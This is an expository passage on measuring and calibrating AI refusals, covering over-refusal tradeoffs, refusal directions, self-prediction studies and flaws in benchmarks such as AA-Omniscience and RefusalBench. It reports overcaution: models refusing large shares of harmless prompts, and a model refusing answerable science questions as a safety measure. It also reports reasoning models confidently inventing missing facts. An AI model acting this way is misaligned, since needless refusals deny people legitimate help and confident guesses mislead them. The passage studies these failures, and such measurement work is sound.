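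Training only on refusals caused severe over-refusal. In one version, the model's refusal rate on forbidden political requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its rate of unsafe responses on three general harm tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But its refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest, a common over-refusal test, rose from 2% to 74%, which the harm tests alone would not have shown.

In a separate comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 legitimate counterparts of forbidden requests to the training data. On the test pairs, the refusal rate for legitimate prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while the rate for forbidden ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

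Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the costs and on how common harmful requests are. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful. If a change increases refusal of harmful requests by $\Delta H$ and refusal of harmless ones by $\Delta B$, it lowers the total cost when

$$\pi R\,\Delta H > (1-\pi)\,\Delta B.$$

Training on pairs lowers the refusal rate by 4.2 percentage points for forbidden requests and by 28.8 points for allowed ones. If answering a forbidden request counts as 19 times as bad as refusing an allowed one, this training reduces the weighted total of errors when fewer than about 27% of requests are forbidden. It would increase that total on the test, where half of the requests are forbidden. A developer therefore needs both refusal rates and an estimate of the share of real requests that are forbidden.

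General compliance data also reduced over-refusal, but the effect depended on which model wrote the replies. When the researchers replaced another model's helpful replies with checked replies from Qwen3-8B itself, refusals on XSTest fell from 15% to 5%, while unsafe responses rose modestly. These experiments cover one policy and mostly one model, so the sizes of the effects may differ for other policies and models.

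### Choosing a target for Arabic models

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, studied the same tradeoff in five models that can answer in Arabic. They tested the models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. As in the political experiment, training only on refusals soon made the models refuse almost everything. Mixing in helpful replies gave more useful results, and the researchers searched many training mixtures for the lowest harmless refusal rate that met each target for harmful prompts:

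| Model | At least 85% of harmful prompts refused | At least 90% | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 16.5% | 16.5% | 39.9% |
| Fanar | 9.4% | 14.0% | Not reached |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% | 22.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% | 22.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% | 18.6% | 27.3% |

Zbib and colleagues use a 90% target as an illustration and say that deployers should set the target based on their own costs. With a cost ratio of 19, moving from the 90% target to a 95% target is worthwhile only if at least roughly 15 to 17% of requests are harmful, depending on the model. About 10% of requests in the test set are harmful. The required share is probably higher, because this calculation treats every failure to refuse as a harmful answer. Of the 44 such responses the researchers examined, 25 gave harmful help, and the rest were partial refusals, safe redirections or confused replies.

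The effect of adding a guard, a separate model that screens for harm, also varied. The researchers used Llama Guard 3, which does not officially support Arabic. Adding it to the original Fanar model reduced refusal of harmless prompts from 28.8% to 5.4% and raised refusal of harmful ones from 74.7% to 82.2%. A filter that only blocks requests could not reduce refusals, so the combined system must have answered some prompts that Fanar alone refused. After the five models were trained on mixed data, adding the guard lowered refusal of harmful prompts in four of them. For Qwen2.5-3B, refusal fell from 92.8% to 82.4% on harmful prompts and from 22.6% to 14.8% on harmless ones.

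A threshold on internal scores didn't transfer between models. A direction in each model's activations separated harmful from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96, but the scores had different scales, so the same threshold could be strict for one model and loose for another. A developer who adds a guard or changes the model should measure the refusal rates for harmful and harmless cases again.

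### Predicting a model's own refusals

If models knew when they were likely to refuse, a system could send uncertain cases to a person. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals, using 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each worded in three ways. A model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation, and Gondil compared its response with the prediction.

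The table groups requests by how often the model refused them across the different wordings. The last five columns give the share of correct predictions.

| Model | Calibration error | All requests | Refused 0–20% of the time | 20–40% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.017 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.048 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
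| GPT-5.2 | 0.095 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.216 | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

Llama was poorly calibrated and strongly biased towards predicting refusal. It was almost always right about requests it consistently refused, but wrong about 31% of those it usually answered. It separated the two kinds of request about as well as the Claude models did, so correcting the bias could improve its predictions considerably.

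All four models' predictions were less accurate for requests that they sometimes answered and sometimes refused. With three wordings, a refusal rate of 20 to 40% normally means one refusal in three. Always predicting an answer would then be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did no better than that, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better. Gondil also reports that almost no requests had refusal rates between 40 and 60% and concludes that models rarely face real ambiguity. But three wordings can't normally produce a rate in that range, so the study's design may explain why there were so few.

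The models refused only 0.3% of the requests that Gondil had labelled "borderline", so it was usually easy to predict whether they would refuse one. They refused 57% of the requests labelled "likely harmful", and predictions were worst for those. A developer should therefore find a model's boundary by measuring its refusals, since people's guesses about which requests are borderline may be wrong.

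Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of requests and was correct on 98.3% of those. It was correct on roughly 80% of the rest, which makes them reasonable candidates for human review. Sending only lower-rated requests to review would fail for Llama, which was correct only 76.3% of the time at its highest confidence. GPT-5.2 was also overconfident, giving its highest rating to 80% of its errors.

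These results measure whether a model can predict its behaviour, not whether the behaviour is right. A model that refused every question about locks, and predicted each refusal, would have perfect accuracy and calibration on those questions. The results also depend on whether partial refusals count as refusals. Gondil counted them as refusals. Counting only full refusals reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed because it rarely gave partial refusals.

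### Whether refusal has a single direction

A margin reduces the decision to one number, which seems natural if refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations, as research from 2024 argued. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that this account is incomplete. They compared 11 categories of declining, including safety refusals, incomplete questions, unsupported requests and over-refusal. For each, they computed a direction from average activations, as Son and colleagues had done for missing knowledge and harm.

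The resulting directions differed. In Gemma-2-9B, cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles, with similarities close to zero. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or unsupported requests. Son and colleagues found a higher similarity between their two directions, perhaps partly because they used closely matched prompts and reported the layer with the greatest similarity.

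Adding any of the 11 directions to the activations had much the same effect on how often the model declined. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Joad and colleagues also found some internal features shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to particular kinds. One number may therefore describe how strongly a model tends to decline, even though several internal features contribute to that tendency.

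Computing the score from several directions can still improve classification. When Aziz and colleagues gave their harm classifier ten directions instead of one, its average F1 in low-resource languages rose from 0.776 to 0.810. The classifier still combined them into a single score and compared it with a threshold. Evidence for several directions is therefore a reason to compute the margin from more than one of them, rather than to stop using a margin.

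More seriously, a refusal margin doesn't identify the reason for declining. A question with missing information and a request for dangerous instructions could have the same margin, although the model should ask for clarification in the first case and refuse in the second. To apply the 5% rule, a developer needs a score trained to predict harm.

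## Testing whether refusals are calibrated

A developer who has chosen a score and a threshold still has to find out whether the finished system declines the right questions. The test questions must have played no part in training the model, calibrating its score or choosing the threshold. For a system that filters answers by confidence, the test has five steps:

1. Collect questions like those that users ask.
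2. Have the model answer all of them, including the ones it would normally decline. Save each answer with its confidence score, and grade the answers once.
3. Raise the threshold from the lowest score to the highest, and plot selective risk against coverage.
4. Using penalties agreed beforehand, calculate the average score at the threshold the system will use.
5. Compare that score with the scores for always answering and always declining.

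The answers have to stay fixed while the threshold changes. If the model generated new answers at each threshold, a fall in errors could come from luckier samples rather than better choices about which answers to withhold.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions and gets 600 right. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions when a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 point in one column and 3 in the other.

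| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Selective risk | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 20.0 | −60.0 |
| 0.50 | 700 | 154 | 22% | 39.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.75 | 450 | 54 | 12% | 34.2 | 23.4 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

Selective risk falls as the threshold rises, so the confidence scores contain information. If they were random, selective risk would stay near 40% at every threshold. The best of these thresholds is 0.50 for a penalty of 1 and 0.75 for a penalty of 3, the values the cost formula gives. A best score at a very different threshold would have suggested poor calibration.

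Selective risk at high thresholds is estimated from few errors. With 10 wrong answers out of 200, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4% to 9%. When comparing two systems, the tester should give both the same questions and calculate an interval for the difference between their scores, because some of the random variation from the choice of questions then cancels out.

A model that declines on its own, without an adjustable threshold, produces only one point on the plot. The tester can ask for a best guess after each abstention to see how many of the withheld answers would have been right. The tester can also compare the model with a filter set to the same coverage. For policy refusal, the tester labels requests as harmful or harmless and reports the refusal rate for each group. The over-refusal tests described earlier can be used here.

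### How a single number misleads

Public leaderboards usually give one point per model, summarised in one or two numbers. A prominent example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. The model has no search tool and is told in its prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

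With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the numbers of responses in those four classes, the two main measures are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model did not get right, so it differs from selective risk. Here are two imaginary models on 100 questions, with no partial answers:

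| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 10 | 44% |
| Cautious | 10 | 4 | 86 | 4.4% | 6 | 29% |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | Undefined |

The bold model's hallucination rate is eighteen times the cautious model's, but its net score is higher. Neither measure is enough to decide which model is better for a given use. If an error loses $w$ points, the bold model scores $50-40w$ and the cautious one $10-4w$, so the cautious model scores higher when $w$ exceeds 1.11. When $w$ exceeds 1.25, the bold model scores lower than a system that never answers.

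Combining the measures doesn't remove the problem. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's general index of model ability gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that always declined would therefore get 5 of the 15 points, and so would a model that always answered and was right half the time.

### Current results

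The current version has 3,000 private questions, and Artificial Analysis runs each one once. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These changes lowered net scores by an average of 2 points.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, when run at maximum effort. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%.

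We can calculate the leader's hallucination rate from its other two figures. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions. It failed to get 21% right, and 12/21 is 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51 and 63%.) So when Fable 5.2 doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it declines or gives a partial answer. It still has the highest net score because the questions it doesn't get right are now a small part of the test. Leaving partial answers aside, about 13% of its answers are wrong.

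The leaderboard figures aren't enough to say that Fable 5.2 is badly calibrated. With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, so even a well-calibrated model will give some wrong answers. To judge whether it should have declined the 12% of questions it got wrong, we would need its confidence on each one, which the leaderboard doesn't give. We can still work out which penalties its current behaviour is acceptable for. With a penalty of 3 it would score 43, still far above zero, but with a penalty of 9 it would score −29. A developer for whom errors are that harmful would need to add a filter.

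A model that answers few questions correctly can likewise have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B's rate is 8%. If its accuracy were, for instance, 5%, then out of 100 questions it would answer five correctly and 7.6 (8% of the other 95) incorrectly. About 60% of its answers would be wrong, and its net score would be slightly below that of a system that always declines.

The top scores have risen more because models know more than because they decline more often when they don't know the answer. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led with an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, which implies a hallucination rate of 49%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always declined would have placed fourth. The current leader's net score is 62 points higher, although its hallucination rate is, if anything, slightly higher too. It gives fewer wrong answers because there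 are far fewer questions it can't answer. The two versions of the test have different questions, but that change affected scores little by comparison.

Two models with the same net score can also behave differently. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for the earlier Fable 5. Fable 5.1 therefore gave 23.8 wrong answers per 100 questions and Fable 5 gave 22.0, but both had a net score of 43.4. Fable 5 is the better choice for anyone who considers an error worse than a missing answer.

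Small gaps in the table may mean little. The three Fable 5.2 effort settings at the top have net scores of 67, 65 and 64, and with 3,000 questions, each score has a sampling error of about ±2.4 points. The differences between them are probably more certain than that because all three settings answered the same questions, but we can't calculate how much more certain from the published figures.

### Low confidence instead of a refusal

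Counting refusals also misses models that express doubt in another way. In July 2026, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of famous books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on a particular day. Each model chose one of four options and stated the probability that its choice was right. The researchers ran the whole set three times.

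The Claude and Gemini 3.1 models almost never refused. When they were unsure, they picked an option and stated a low probability, often the 25% expected from a blind guess. A tester who counted only refusals would conclude that these models fail to refuse when they should, but a system could withhold many of the doubtful answers by applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence.

How well that would work depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

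The top two models have equal scores but differ in a way that matters for abstention. Part of the Brier score, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, depends only on the overall accuracy $\bar y$, and a model can beat that value only if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, which gives a reference value of 0.182, and it beat that value by 0.079. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 83% of the time and beat its reference value by only 0.040. Gemini's good score therefore comes more from its accuracy, while Opus's comes more from its confidence. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question improved on the reference value by 0.103, more than either model.

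How refusals are scored also affects the ranking. The researchers treated each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because excluding refusals would unfairly favor models that refuse the hardest questions. GPT-5 Nano refused or gave an unreadable answer 18.7% of the time. Excluding those responses would improve its Brier score from 0.133 to about 0.12, the same as GPT-5 at high effort.

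The test is small, with 50 questions of each kind, and none of its models is among the current leaders.

### Defective questions

Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether a model declines to answer when the question or its source material is flawed. In these cases, the model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether it should decline, as in the example of the dog whose owner left out its weight.

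In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) started with 100 questions that all the leading models they tested had answered correctly from a supplied passage. They then had language models damage the question or the passage in controlled ways, such as removing a key fact or adding a contradiction. The question was still answerable after mild damage, and the model was expected to answer it. Moderate or severe damage made the question unanswerable, so the model had to decline and pick the right reason from a list. They built a second set in the same way from questions that draw on several documents.

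Claude 4 Sonnet did best on the single-passage set, declining for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that required a refusal. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the set with several documents, at 47.4%, compared with 36.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A refusal that misidentifies the defect counts as wrong. It still protects the user from a false answer, but it may lead them to look for the wrong missing information.

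A test needs answerable questions as well as cases where the model should decline. GPT-4o, for example, failed to decline in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also declined more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Across models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer of one error tended to make more of the other. A negative correlation is expected if models differ mainly in their threshold for declining.

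Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and measured how often each model abstained when it should. Model size had almost no effect on abstention. Reasoning training reduced it, and two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy but generally reduced abstention further. The models often filled in the missing information themselves, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

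These results describe models such as GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and the link between reasoning and reckless answers doesn't hold for newer models in general. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort has one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. In *Confidence Bench*, GPT-5 had a better Brier score at standard and high effort (0.117 and 0.121) than at low effort (0.141). However, both tests mostly concern missing knowledge or difficult reasoning, and a model could have improved on them while still inventing a fact missing from the question, such as a dog's weight. The puzzle experiment described earlier provides the closest evidence on defective questions. In it, newer models acted less readily on vague instructions than GPT-4.1 did. A developer whose users often leave out information should run similar tests on the current model before assuming that it shares the older models' failures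 or the newer models' caution.

### Faults in the test

A flawed test can make a good system look bad, or the reverse. A common cause is a grader that rejects valid answers, as in the audit by Terven and colleagues. The effect is visible at the high-confidence end of the risk-coverage curve. If a grader rejects 5% of right answers at random, selective risk levels off at about 5% however high the threshold is set. The quickest check is to read the most confident answers that were marked wrong.

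Some of these decisions are matters of convention. Jackson and colleagues told their grader to mark "1.5" wrong if the reference answer is software version "1.5.0". The grader should mark "100.2 million" correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" only partially correct when the reference is 28. If a response says it doesn't know and then offers two names, one of them right, it counts as not attempted. Models can therefore gain or lose points through phrasing, and can guess without penalty if they hedge.

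Judging whether a response declines at all can be just as error-prone. AbstentionBench's automatic judge agreed with people on 88% of a sample of responses. If it mistook refusals for answers at the same rate as answers for refusals, it would shrink every measured difference between models to about three quarters of its true size. In RefusalBench, models both wrote and checked the test questions, and they approved 91% of their own single-passage questions but only 82% of one another's. RefusalBench kept only questions that every model approved, yet a human expert still rejected 7% of a sample from one set and 12% from the other.

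Tuning a threshold on the test questions produces gains that vanish on new questions. The possible thresholds include always answering and always declining, so the tuned threshold can never score below either on the questions used to tune it. Suppose the confidence scores are random, the model is right half the time, and a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1, and declining scores 0. Every threshold then scores zero on average, but a tester who picks the best one on 100 questions will see an average gain of about 7.5 points. One warning sign is that the best threshold changes sharply when the tester removes a few questions at random.

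Training on the test questions does similar damage, so Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. It also publishes a small sample, and across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. This is weak evidence about whether developers have trained on the public questions, because the company chose the sample to match the private set and had only just released it. A new model scoring much higher on the public questions than on the private ones would be stronger evidence of such training.

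Models may also refuse because of a question's topic rather than because they are unsure of the answer. In *Confidence Bench*, the OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models often refused to give a word from a well-known book, mostly on copyright grounds, and the scoring rule counted this as uncertainty. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a larger distortion. Claude Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions as a safety measure, and developers can have the system pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The system scored 93.18% this way on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when Fable 5's refusals were counted as failures. The older model therefore correctly answered at least 37.6% of the full question set after Fable 5 had refused, so Fable 5 probably didn't refuse those questions because they were too difficult.

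Policy refusals tend to cluster in one subject, on questions that a weaker model can answer. Another check is to reword a question to remove an alarming term. The tester should report policy refusals separately from abstentions and state whether a second model answered in their place. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 in June 2026, the system passed about 8% of tasks across the whole index to a fallback model, many of them from science-heavy tests and some from AA-Omniscience. The leading results for Fable 5.2 also come from a system with a fallback, so they may not be the work of one model.

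Wording can matter even when the topic is harmless. The tests with substitute words showed that some models tend to choose an "Unknown" option regardless of what they know. Artificial Analysis now checks whether a model's multiple-choice decisions stay the same when the options are reordered or reworded.

Finally, the test questions may be unlike those in real use. Test designers include many unanswerable questions because collecting enough of them at their natural rate would take too long, but this makes declining too often look less harmful than it is. Suppose a model has GPT-4o's error rates from RefusalBench and 2% of real questions are unanswerable. Out of 1,000 questions, it would wrongly answer about one of the 20 unanswerable ones and needlessly decline about 590 of the other 980. On a test of 1,000 questions split evenly between the two kinds, the same model would give about 22 wrong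 answers and 300 needless refusals, so needless refusals would seem much less common relative to wrong answers. The real number of needless refusals would probably be smaller than 590, because RefusalBench's answerable questions contain mild defects that ordinary ones lack.

A tester can detect an unrepresentative set of questions by reweighting it to match a sample of real ones by subject, difficulty and share of unanswerable cases, then checking whether the results change. AA-Omniscience would need such an adjustment for most purposes because its questions are in English, ask for short exact answers and are hard enough that only an expert would know them. It also gives the model no search tool, whereas a deployed model might look up the answer to a question it declines on the test.
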